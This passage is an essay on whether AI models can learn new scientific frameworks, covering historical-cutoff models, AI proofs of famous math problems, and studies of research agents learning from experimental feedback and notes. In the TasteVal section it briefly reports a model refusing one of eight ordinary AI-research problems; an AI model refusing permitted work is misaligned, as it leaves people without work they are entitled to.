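Current historical models are too weak for their failures to settle the question. Luo and colleagues tested several on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions on which guessing scores about 25%. Their own model, TypewriterLM, has a training cutoff of 1913.

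| Model | Training text | Weights (billions) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsule | 1800–1875 | 1.2 | 30 |
| GPT-1900 | Up to 1900 | 3.3 | 37 |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.2 | 43 |
| Talkie | Up to 1930 | 13 | 56 |
| GPT-2 XL | Up to 2019 | 1.6 | 51 |
| Qwen3-4B | Up to 2025 | 4 | 77 |

Some of the questions may assume modern knowledge, but a model that gets only 37% of school science questions right would probably not discover quantum mechanics even if it had all the concepts it needed. Talkie scores only slightly higher than GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with an eighth as many weights.

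Poor scans are part of the reason. Software that turns images of old pages into text makes mistakes, such as "Emerald Cit4" in *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*. Levine and colleagues found that training on such text was 30% as efficient as training on text copied by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription software makes fewer mistakes, but it sometimes inserts modern facts.

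Leaked knowledge has the opposite effect, because it can make a model seem to have discovered something that was in its training data. Leaks may occur when a reprint of an old book has a modern introduction or a library records the wrong date. Information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War leaked into Talkie. Its developers also used current versions of Anthropic's Claude to train it in conversation, which is another possible source of leaks. Luo and colleagues used a stricter method for conversational training, limiting answers to words from a historical passage and a short list of function words. They still don't think anyone can remove every leak from scanned text. If Machina Mirabilis had described light quanta correctly, one would first have to check its training data for leaks, such as a footnote about Einstein.

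### A decisive test

To test whether documents can replace missing concepts, researchers would need a much stronger model with an early cutoff. Old text alone may not be enough to train one. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of it, but expect a model trained on this text to be only about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Developers could add reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers, provided the problems contain no later ideas. They could also filter modern text, as Byrnes imagined.

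The model would have to be compared with a twin that has the same design and training, except that the twin's training text includes the new framework. If the two did equally well in other subjects, any difference in the framework's own subject would probably be due to the missing concepts. Talkie's modern twin is unsuitable for this comparison because nearly all of its training text is different.

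Suppose the cutoff is the end of 1924 and the documents are the founding papers of quantum mechanics from 1925 and 1926. (Most are in German, so a model trained on English would need translations without modern notes.) One question could be how likely an electron with an energy of 1 electronvolt is to pass a barrier that is 2 electronvolts high and half a nanometre wide. In classical physics it never gets through. In quantum mechanics, when the electron's energy is half the height of the barrier, the probability is

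1 / cosh²(κL)

Here L is the width of the barrier, and κ, which depends on the electron's mass and the missing energy, is about 5.1 per nanometre. The answer is about 2.4%. Physicists first worked out this effect, called tunnelling, in 1927 and 1928, so the papers don't contain it. A model that still treated the electron as a tiny ball would answer zero, and we could tell from that error which old concept it was using.

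Researchers should ask such questions with and without the papers, because correct answers without them would suggest that later texts had leaked into the training data. They should also let the model reason at length in writing, and train another copy of it on the papers and on exercises. If the old model with the papers did nearly as well as the retrained copy, documents would be enough for this framework. If only the retrained copy did well, that would support Byrnes. The test would need to cover several frameworks, since quantum mechanics may be unusually hard or unusually close to older physics.

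A test of invention, by contrast, must give the model no papers from after the cutoff. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes assessing whether AI can independently rediscover known breakthroughs. For general relativity, Hassabis's cutoff of 1911 may be too late to test the leap that Zahavy has in mind. In 1907, Einstein published the idea that acceleration mimics gravity, so the model might have read it in training. It would then mainly have to do the long mathematical search that followed, which Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly manage. A model with a cutoff of 1906 would have to find the idea itself, and researchers could check its theory against the extra 43 arcseconds per century in the precession of Mercury's orbit.

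## Open mathematical problems solved by AI

Historical models have to work without the concepts that came later, whereas the models that recently solved famous problems in mathematics were probably trained on most of published mathematics. A correct proof doesn't show how much of it was new. Its ideas may come from a published solution, a combination of known methods, or a new concept.

### Ten solutions that already existed

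The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, and Thomas Bloom maintains the standard list of them. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that a model had solved ten of the open ones. According to Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026), Bloom pointed out within days that the model had only found solutions already in print. Demis Hassabis called the episode embarrassing, and the OpenAI executive who had posted the claim deleted it.

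The model only retrieved existing solutions and added no mathematics of its own, but this was still useful. A problem can stay on such a list for years because the person who keeps the list doesn't know it has been solved. The paper that solves it may use different terms and never mention Erdős, so a search for the obvious words would miss it. People are poor at finding precedents of this kind, as the experiments with the fortress story showed.

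### Points one unit apart

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a unit square give four such pairs, one for each side. In a large square grid with a spacing of one unit, each point away from the edge has four partners one unit away. If the grid is finer, so that five steps make one unit, each of these points has 12 partners, because 3² + 4² = 5². Four lie along the grid lines, and eight lie three steps in one direction and four in the other. Other spacings give more partners on larger grids, but the number per point grows extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

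The model found an arrangement in which the number of pairs grows at least as fast as n^(1+ε), for some fixed ε > 0. The mathematician Will Sawin soon refined it to an exponent of about 1.014, as vzocca explains in *A Discovery by Accident?*. Doubling the number of points then multiplies the number of pairs by 2^1.014, or about 2.02. The Decoder quotes Sawin describing this as a gain of roughly one percent per doubling, where Erdős had expected practically none. The exact growth rate is still unknown, because the best known upper bound, n^(4/3), is higher.

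The disproof was mainly a new combination of existing ideas. Quanta Magazine calls it innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and vzocca traces the approach to three separate bodies of earlier work. Mullainathan likewise judges that the model combined existing ideas with small new abstractions. According to 张, Mullainathan also doesn't think the model found the answer by simple brute force.

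Persistence probably mattered too. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman says models can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" than people without getting overwhelmed. Few mathematicians had looked for a counterexample, and this one required a long, tedious construction with no early sign of success. Several experts also thought a proof of the conjecture would have been mathematically richer. A proof would have had to explain why every arrangement falls short, while a counterexample needs only one good arrangement.

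### Fluids that reach infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids with friction. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the answer. Its version of the problem allows a smooth outside force to stir the fluid. A smooth force has no jumps, and neither does its rate of change, the rate of change of that, and so on.

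The strategy behind the recent work comes from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, summarizes it with an abstract equation, N(u) = f, in which u is the flow, N stands for the equation of motion and f is the outside force. One starts with a slowly varying flow u₁ that needs the force f₁, and adds a finely rippled correction u₂:

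N(u₁ + u₂) = f₁ + f₂

The correction should be large while the extra force f₂ is tiny. This is possible because the slow flow amplifies the ripples exponentially, as Tao (2026) explains in a shorter post. Once the ripples take over, they can amplify still finer ripples. If the stages last 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a second and so on, infinitely many fit into one second. If each stage also doubles the speed, the speed grows without limit.

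The hard part is keeping the total force smooth. Suppose the ripples at stage n are so fine that each rate of change of their force is 10ⁿ times larger than the one before. If the force itself has size 10⁻³ⁿ, it shrinks from stage to stage, and so do its first two rates of change. But the third stays at size 1 and the fourth grows without limit, so the total force isn't smooth. With a force of size 10^(−n²), the k-th rate of change has size 10^(kn − n²), which eventually shrinks as n grows, for every k. The real estimates are much more complicated. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had achieved only limited smoothness.

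In early September 2026, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced full smoothness for three simpler fluid equations, with heavy help from AI. Twelve hours later, OpenAI announced a solution for Navier–Stokes. Its flow is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches long and thin. The terms in the equation become enormous but cancel so precisely that only a smooth force remains. A computer had checked the proof in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs precisely enough for software to verify each step.

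Credit for the result is disputed. Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI benefited from the work he and Alpöge had done with its products. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says its proofs differ significantly. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports, however, that both teams relied heavily on the ideas of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, calls those two the heroes of the story.

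According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 copies of a model ran at once as agents and reached the solution 88 hours after the first ones started, having sent 2.7 million messages. They could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Nearly 100 agents had first solved a related problem about frictionless fluids, and OpenAI put that solution into the prompts of the agents working on Navier–Stokes. Later it gathered the most useful insights from each group of agents and passed them to the others.

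The agents therefore built on results that were in their context windows and can't have been in their training text. This is good evidence that documents can be enough when they contain new results in familiar terms. However, the weights changed partway through, when OpenAI moved the agents to a further trained version of the model.

On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge published a proof for the case with no outside force. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof follows one of the expected paths. A computer first constructs an approximate flow that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, and a proof then shows that an exact flow exists close to it. Similarly, squaring 1.414 and 1.415 shows that 2 has a square root between them, even if the exact root is unknown. Thomas Hou and Guo Luo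 had used a similar approach for a fluid in a cylinder in 2013, and it had since become the most common way to attack such problems, so AI helped to carry out a plan that specialists already had.

### Hundreds of results in one day

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372, out of about 4,000 problems that the company gave its model. OpenAI considers 63% of the 372 fully solved. The complaint about the Erdős disproof applies only to the 78 results that are counterexamples, about a fifth of the total. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing, compared with several million dollars for Navier–Stokes.

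The most important result is the proof by OpenAI's model of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Both hypotheses concern the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. A simple formula predicts about how many primes there are up to a number x. Each relevant zero adds a wave to the formula's error, and the height of the wave grows like x^σ, where σ is the zero's real part. The Riemann hypothesis states that σ is always 1/2, which for x = 10²⁰ means errors of around 10¹⁰, ignoring smaller factors. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis states only that σ stays below some fixed number less than 1. If that number were 0.9, the errors could reach 10¹⁸.

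The proof needed no new concepts, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), although mathematicians had long expected that even this weaker statement would require them. Alexander Dunn, a number theorist whose techniques appear in the proof, calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". In The New York Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich says that a person who had done this would get an "instant Fields Medal", the best-known prize in mathematics. Mathematicians evidently value some combinations of old ideas as highly as new concepts.

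Henry Yuen had a similar impression of another OpenAI proof. In 2016 Yuen showed that when two players with quantum equipment play many copies of a difficult game at once, their chance of winning all of them falls as the number of copies grows, but could not show that it falls exponentially. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen writes that the new proof starts where the 2016 paper stopped and adds techniques that are "probably known, in some collective fashion" to specialists in other areas. A model that has learned from all of these areas can connect them more easily than a researcher who first has to meet the right colleague.

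OpenAI also published a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. With n measurements, the direct calculation takes about n² steps. The usual fast method repeatedly splits the signal into halves and takes about n log n. *The Mathocalypse*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, reports that the new algorithms need very slightly fewer steps than that, both for the Fourier transform and for multiplying whole numbers. Most experts had believed that n log n was the best possible for multiplication. In November OpenAI proved that the minimum for the Fourier transform, in a standard model of computation, is about n√(log n) steps. For a million measurements, log n is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the possible saving is modest. The result overturns an expectation, but the quasi-Riemann proof shows that this can happen without a new concept.

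### A chain in place of a derivative

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and a generalized version. He released 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that two independent checking programs accepted the proof, and that it assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

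Alpöge says the proof descends from an argument by Stepanov, who had settled an analogous question about equations in a simpler number system. To bound the number of solutions to an equation, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that has several zeros at each solution, as (x − 2)³ has three zeros at 2. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has ten at each solution, there can be at most 100 solutions. The method uses derivatives to check for repeated zeros, but whole numbers have no derivatives, so nobody knew how to use it on the primes.

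The new proof imitates repeated zeros with a long chain of theta lifts, known operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X links, or 1,000 for X = 1,000,000. The chain gives an upper limit on certain sums over primes, according to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). A zero with a real part above 1/2 would add a wave that eventually pushes these sums past the limit, so no such zero exists. The relevant zeros come in pairs whose real parts are symmetric around 1/2, so none can lie below 1/2 either.

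Most of the material is old. Tao's first impression was that the proof uses "the full power" of modern work on the Langlands program, a large network of results and conjectures linking number theory to symmetric functions. Alpöge writes that he brought two ideas from a simpler problem, one of which was itself new, and guided the work to the right setting before Claude "far outpaced" him. He also recognized part of Stepanov's method in an argument by OpenAI.

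Using a chain of lifts in place of repeated zeros may well count as a new idea. But Alpöge is not a neutral judge, and other specialists are still working through the proof. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard gave Scientific American an independent opinion on a smaller result about the zeta function, which Claude had produced in August. He said that the problem needed "a new real idea" and that the result seemed to provide one.

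### Why mathematics suits these systems

Mathematicians have spent centuries building concepts and writing them down precisely, so a model can learn many of them in training. Solving a problem usually requires no new data from the world. A computer can also check a finished proof, which makes it practical to try many times. If a model has one chance in a thousand of solving a problem on each independent attempt, 5,000 attempts give it a 99% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰). Without a reliable check, the few correct answers would be lost among thousands of wrong ones. It hardly mattered that OpenAI's model failed on more than 90% of its problems in October.

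Lean still requires some human judgement, since someone has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed this for its proofs. Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, and OpenAI had already withdrawn three and repaired 14.

Mathematicians can also test an idea before anyone has a complete proof. Anthropic describes a 54-hour session in which one copy of a model directed others that were working on the Riemann hypothesis. It usually told them to try each approach on a similar function for which the hypothesis is known to be false. An argument that also works for that function must contain a mistake. In most sciences, a comparable test would require an experiment. The directing copy never used the internet and relied on its weights and the other copies' reports.

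### Old claims and the missing test

In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* stated that no single AI result was "a world-beating breakthrough". That was no longer true by the autumn. The October 2025 episode had seemed to support the view that language models can only find or repeat published work, but the later proofs refute that view.

At least one famous problem that specialists had believed would require new concepts was solved without them. People may therefore overestimate how much research depends on new frameworks, because those working in a field find it hard to tell a missing concept from a connection that nobody has noticed. Several forecasters have shortened their timelines because of these results.

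Byrnes's prediction, however, is about a model that lacks a whole framework, and nobody has removed the Langlands program from a model's training text and then given the model the papers. These systems already had the concepts in their weights, so their success is compatible with the view that the concepts have to be there. The proofs also don't refute Zahavy's claim that language models can't find new axioms, because a proof in Lean starts from axioms that people have already accepted. The relativity test would examine that claim. The 17 million lines may still contain an important new concept that no reader has recognized yet.

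### Solving and understanding

In September 2026, Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists published the statement *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They think AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks.

Navier–Stokes illustrates their concern. Engineers already know how well the equations work in practice, and Tao (2026) doubts that an answer would change weather forecasting much. The problem's value lay in the ideas people would develop while trying to solve it, and Tao warned a few days before OpenAI's announcement that a solution generated mostly by AI could spoil the problem as a source of such ideas. Two weeks after the announcement, Maynard said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing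 (so far)* (2026) that extracting any human understanding from the 166-page proof had been very difficult.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, described understanding to Fortune (2026) as making a result "fit in your brain" so well that you could regenerate it yourself. By that standard, nobody understands the Riemann proof. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true", Buzzard said, as quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026). The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a text isn't a proof unless it gives people insight.

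Others think the results stand without it. Romero (2026) points out in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that we now know the hypothesis is true even if we don't know why. This has practical consequences because many theorems assume some version of it. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime, but he could prove that it always works only by assuming the generalized hypothesis. That assumption is now a theorem, whether or not anyone can follow the proof. We can rely on such results even if their arguments don't count as proofs under De Toffoli and Duede's definition.

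The two sides may also be arguing partly about the delay between a proof's appearance and people understanding it. Experts had worked through the quasi-Riemann proof within two weeks, and a shortened version of the Riemann proof appeared five days after the original. Rubinstein, with help from several AI models, is writing a guide to it for readers who know classical number theory.

AI systems will need such explanations too. At ten tokens per line, the original Lean proof would come to 170 million tokens, 170 times the size of a one-million-token context window. A model that hadn't learned the proof in training could read only small pieces of it at a time. Rubinstein's draft guide has 265 pages, or about 130,000 tokens at 500 tokens per page, so it would fit easily. Once finished, it could serve as the textbook in a small test of Byrnes's prediction. Researchers could give it to a model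 trained before November 2026 and ask for a result that needs the chain of lifts and isn't in the guide.

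## Research agents that learn from their own experiments

Most sciences, unlike much of mathematics, depend on new data from experiments, and an agent can't look up a result that nobody has recorded yet. An agent with fixed weights can use new results only by keeping them in its context window or in notes. Success alone doesn't prove that it used them, because it could have succeeded using only what it learned in training.

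### Genes that change how a cell looks

Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026) at the biotechnology company Owkin separated the two in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, using a public collection of cell images. Laboratories had switched off about 8,000 genes, one at a time, and measured thousands of features of the stained cells, such as the brightness of the nucleus. An agent had to find genes that affect one particular feature, which only 1% to 2% of them do. It chose 100 genes at a time, receiving the recorded results after each batch, until it had tested 1,000. The researchers repeated this ten times for each of ten features under each of eight conditions, for a total of 800 runs. The table gives the main results, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the language model.

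| How the 1,000 genes were chosen | Average number of hits |
|---|---|
| At random | 11.0 |
| By a standard statistical method that uses the results | 19.5 |
| By the model, without any results | 20.4 |
| By the model, with shuffled results | 18.4 |
| By the model, with the real results | 29.3 |
| By the model, with more detailed results and a running list of hypotheses | 31.4 |

The best agent made 53.4% more discoveries than the one that relied on prior knowledge. This benefit disappeared when the agent was given shuffled results, which had the same format and number of hits per batch but assigned the hits to random genes. The benefit therefore didn't come from a longer prompt simply helping the model remember more biology. For the hardest feature, shuffling reduced the number of hits from 12.8 to 7.6 because the agent followed false leads.

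When it was given real results, the agent mostly used the fact that many proteins work in groups. After one hit in a group, it tested the other members. The agent with the list of hypotheses sometimes made less obvious connections. In one case, hits from several unrelated groups had all changed the texture of the nucleus in the same way, and the agent inferred that each stopped cells in the middle of dividing. Biologists have long known about this state, so the agent was applying a familiar concept to new data.

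The software gave the agent a list of the most common first letters in the names of successful genes, which helped because related genes often have similar names. A run without this hint would show how much of the pattern the model can find on its own. The results were also clean and already on file, whereas a working laboratory has noisy measurements and failed batches.

### Why earlier studies found no effect

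Roohani, Lee and colleagues (2024) reported in *BioDiscoveryAgent* that a language model could choose genetic experiments better than standard statistical methods. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, gave the same agent shuffled results. Across five datasets, the version with Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 53 hits with the real results and 54 with the shuffled ones. Two small open models also did no better with real results. Gupta, Hartford and Liu concluded that the models were choosing genes from prior knowledge and ignoring the feedback.

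Wainrib and colleagues think that these models were too weak. They also found almost no effect with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which averaged 20.1 hits without experimental results and 21.8 with them. Without results, Sonnet 4.6 did hardly better than Sonnet 4.5, so its advantage came almost entirely from using them. But Sonnet 4.5 may often have drawn the right conclusion from the results and then failed to pick from the list of available genes. When it had results, 45% of the genes it proposed were real genes that weren't on the list, and the software replaced them with random choices. For Sonnet 4.6 the figure was 9%.

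A larger test from the biotechnology company Genentech supports the claim that newer models use feedback, but the effect is much smaller. *Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) used 20 screens, which are experiments that switch off thousands of genes to see which ones matter for some trait. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 4.71 times as many hits as random choice when it received the results, and 4.38 times as many when it didn't. The effect may be smaller partly because Gemini could already guess well. Without results, it did more than four times as well as chance on these screens, while Sonnet 4.6 did less than twice as well as chance on the cell images. This explanation is tentative because the tasks differ in other ways too.

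Edwards and colleagues also trained a small network on 1,349 earlier screens, rewarding it for using the results it received. The network's weights stay fixed during a new screen, so it too learns only from its context. It starts more slowly than Gemini, which has more background knowledge of biology, but keeps improving after Gemini levels off. When Gemini chose the first three batches and the small network chose the other seven, they found 5.67 times as many hits as random choice, more than either did alone.

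A network with fixed weights can therefore learn a lot from its own results if its training included enough practice at doing so. Yang and colleagues found something similar when they trained a small model to use definitions. The practice also carried over to some extent to new types of screen, since the network trained on screens did only slightly worse when its training left out every screen of the type being tested. But all the screens addressed the same kind of question, and in a new field there may be no earlier experiments to practise on.

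### Learning an unfamiliar database

*Continual Learning Bench*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covers a wider range of work: software engineering, radio monitoring, disease studies, databases, poker and sales forecasting. In each of these six domains, an agent has to discover the structure of its environment as it goes through a series of related problems. The similarly named CL-bench, by Dou and colleagues, instead tests learning from supplied documents. In *Continual Learning Bench*, "continual learning" has a broad sense that includes keeping text.

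In the database task, the agent answers 40 questions about product reviews and may look up data up to 15 times per question. It scores higher if it uses fewer lookups. The names of the tables and columns are obscure ("vrf" marks a verified purchase), and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. An agent that remembers these details can answer later questions with fewer lookups. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some columns change format, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

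A strong model could score well here without learning anything, so the researchers run each system twice, once with its history and once starting afresh for every problem. The gain is the share of the possible improvement that the history brings, calculated as Hake did for physics courses. A system that saves 20% of its lookups without a history and 40% with one has a gain of 0.2/0.8, or 25%. The best system tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context window and no special memory software, had a gain of 25.4%.

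The next table compares this plain method with three memory systems. In the first, the model keeps its own notes. Mem0 automatically extracts memories and retrieves the most relevant ones, and ACE maintains a list of lessons.

| Model | Whole history | Own notes | Mem0 | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | 20.2% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | – | – |

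Plain context did best overall, but not with every model. Mem0 matched it with GPT-5.4, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained slightly more from its own notes than from plain context, though both differences are well within the margin of error. The memory systems tended to record rules that were too general or no longer true. Agents in all the systems often formed a wrong belief early and kept it despite feedback. They learned almost nothing in the disease studies, where they had to estimate patients' survival from records with inconsistent definitions.

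In late November 2026 the public leaderboard still listed only the original 12 systems, whose models date from the spring or earlier, and gave no human scores. Results from a board game that few people play suggest that newer models may do better. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* lets an agent play the opening part of the game ten times, and scores the better of the last two attempts by how many of 21 objectives the agent reached. The history is too long to keep in full, so the agent must rely on summaries and its own notes. In July 2026, models did no better after eight practice games than without practice. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 reached five more objectives with practice in one version of the test, and other leading models reached two or three more.

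An audit in July had found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. Epoch AI says that more capable models have since taken better notes. In both the game and Owkin's study, then, a conclusion that models can't learn from experience became outdated within about a year. The improvement may be smaller in office work. The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 series of linked assignments from 89 professional roles. Feedback and a second submission raised the share of completed levels by a median of 5.3 percentage points, and some of that gain may come from the second try rather than the feedback.

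### Choosing experiments in AI research

The tests so far give an agent a fixed list of genes or a finished game. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses eight open-ended problems from AI research, where an agent has to think of the experiments itself. Jaffe and Sherburn keep these problems secret but describe one they didn't use. In it, the agent must select the best 500 million tokens of training text for a small model from about five billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. Each language counts equally towards the score, but the collection holds 1.2 billion tokens of German and only 12 million of Zulu. An agent might first try equal shares of each language, which would repeat the Zulu text four or five times, and then test whether filtering out spam helps more than changing the shares.

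The model under test only designs experiments and interprets their results. A separate model writes and runs the code, so programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. Each run can use one processor for 40 hours. The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, to work under the same conditions, and compared each model with the best expert attempt. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and the model reached it in 20, the model was twice as efficient.

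Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight problems. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert attempt. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the final results, regardless of how quickly a model reached them, has improved more steadily, doubling about every 15 months.

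These figures measure skill at research more directly than they measure learning. Unlike Wainrib and colleagues, Jaffe and Sherburn didn't run the models without their results, so a model might be efficient mainly because its training gave it a better first idea. Newer models do show signs of using their results. Older ones such as OpenAI's o1 often just adjusted the settings of their first solution. In 43% of its runs, Claude Fable 5.1 still found an improvement after 30 hours of computing, compared with 21% for GPT-5.

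The experts were better at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest ones first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The models also depended on a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, although with so few problems this could be chance. Researchers in a new field usually have to decide for themselves what counts as progress.

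### Whether any task needed a new concept

*TasteVal* posed new problems that required only existing concepts to solve. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model search the literature and sort 540 of the models' final submissions into four classes.

- "Tuned" submissions follow a known recipe with different settings.
- "Composed" ones combine published parts in a new way.
- "Modified" ones change the structure of at least one part.
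- "Invented" ones contain a part that does not exist in the literature.

None of the 540 experiments was invented, and neither were any of about 1,600 others from the best runs. More efficient runs combined or modified known parts more often. A labeller that looks hard for precedents might miss a small invention, but it also found none among the experts' submissions, of which 72% combined known parts and 8% modified them. The experts set the standard without inventing anything, and a model could beat it the same way. An invention might have scored even higher, since the problems leave a lot of room to improve on the experts' results.

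The other studies are similar in this respect. It is a new fact that a gene affects the nucleus, and a new rule that a certain poker opponent folds too often, but a model learns about genes and poker in training. The agents that succeeded updated their beliefs using concepts they already had. A good deal of everyday research, perhaps most of it, works this way, and current models do it increasingly well with fixed weights.

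*TasteVal* also doesn't test problem selection, because it gives the model its problem. In a separate Anthropic test, called TASTE, models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The right answer is whichever proposal experienced researchers preferred, and Anthropic estimates that other researchers agree with it only 77% of the time. A field that doesn't exist yet has no experienced researchers to provide such answers.

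### Months of work in a field the agent creates

All of these tests are short compared with the work of founding a field. A *TasteVal* run lasts at most five days, Owkin's agents saw ten batches of results, and the longest series in *Continual Learning Bench* has 120 problems. If an agent added 100,000 tokens of results and reasoning a day, it would fill a context window of one million tokens in ten days. It would then have to work from notes or summaries and could no longer keep everything, which was the method that did best in *Continual Learning Bench*.

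The notes would also become harder to use. Any copy of a model can immediately apply a note that electronics prices are in cents. But after the agent had worked for months in a field of its own, its notes would be full of terms it had coined and defined through one another, much like the textbook in Byrnes's thought experiment. The agent could make the notes easier to read by recording the experiments that led to each term, which textbooks often leave out. Still, once the original work has dropped out of the context window, the agent has to read its own notes like any other unfamiliar text.

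## What the cases imply for forecasts of automated research

If an agent can no longer understand its own notes on a new field, its work there has to wait until a model is trained on those notes. A forecast of automated research therefore depends on how often this would happen and how long the wait would be. It also depends on which field AI automates first, because automated AI research might produce systems that learn better.

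### Four views of what has to come first

Byrnes thinks AI needs a new way of learning before it can do what human scientists do, because one forward pass has too few consecutive steps to build a framework from text. He thinks the model without linear algebra would fail just as badly if it were given the notes Arthur Cayley made while inventing the matrix instead of a textbook. He also points out that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, which fits his theory that models rely on concepts from their training. But this spending is weak evidence for the theory, since a model that learned well from documents would also need training data to acquire that skill.

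In an early 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei said that two existing methods, training and in-context learning, "may just be enough" together for his "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Training gives a model much broader knowledge than any person has. He described in-context learning as similar to human learning on the job, but a little weaker and more short-term. He gave the example of a new engineer, who may need six months to learn a company's code, while a model reads the code into its context window.

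Patel objected that programming is unusual because the code records much of what a newcomer has to learn. A video editor, by contrast, spends months learning what an employer and an audience like. Patel suggested that six months of such learning might require a context window of 10 or 100 million tokens, and said that context windows had grown little in about two years. Amodei replied that longer context is an engineering problem, not a research problem. Developers have to train models on longer texts and find enough memory for the stored activations. He guessed, at roughly 50/50 odds, that the "country of geniuses" would arrive within one to three years and could do the editor's job too. He also saw a good chance that developers would solve continual learning within a year or two, so his forecast doesn't depend on long context alone.

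A longer context window would solve only part of the problem. At 100,000 tokens a day, a window of 100 million tokens would hold 1,000 days of an agent's work, so the agent wouldn't have to rely on summaries. If Byrnes is right, though, the agent would still have trouble understanding the new concepts in that record.

Other people think notes and regular releases of new models will be enough, an approach sometimes called prosaic continual learning. After each task, the agent writes a few short notes that stay in its context window and longer documentation it can look up. The next model inherits both. Developers could also reward models for writing notes that help a fresh copy with later tasks.

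The fourth view is that AI research needs few new concepts, so companies could automate it before anyone works out how to make AI learn new frameworks. One of Byrnes's commenters argues that statistics, deep learning and related fields already have well-developed concepts, and that many easy improvements remain. Patel now takes a similar view. The fourth view could be true even if Byrnes is right about linear algebra. If it is true, an automated research team could look for the missing learning method.

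### Fifty days of notes

The case for notes rests partly on simple arithmetic. Suppose a model has a context window of one million tokens and keeps half of it free for the current task. It completes ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of permanent notes after each one, or 10,000 tokens a day. The notes fill the other half of the window after

500,000 / 10,000 = 50 days

If a new model comes out by then, it can start by halving the notes, which frees 250,000 tokens, enough for another 25 days. To get another 50 days, it would have to discard nearly everything or have a window 250,000 tokens larger.

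For most jobs, 10,000 tokens a day is probably far too high an estimate. An agent that answers a company's phones doesn't learn that many new rules every day, and many of its notes could be links to the documentation. At 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days.

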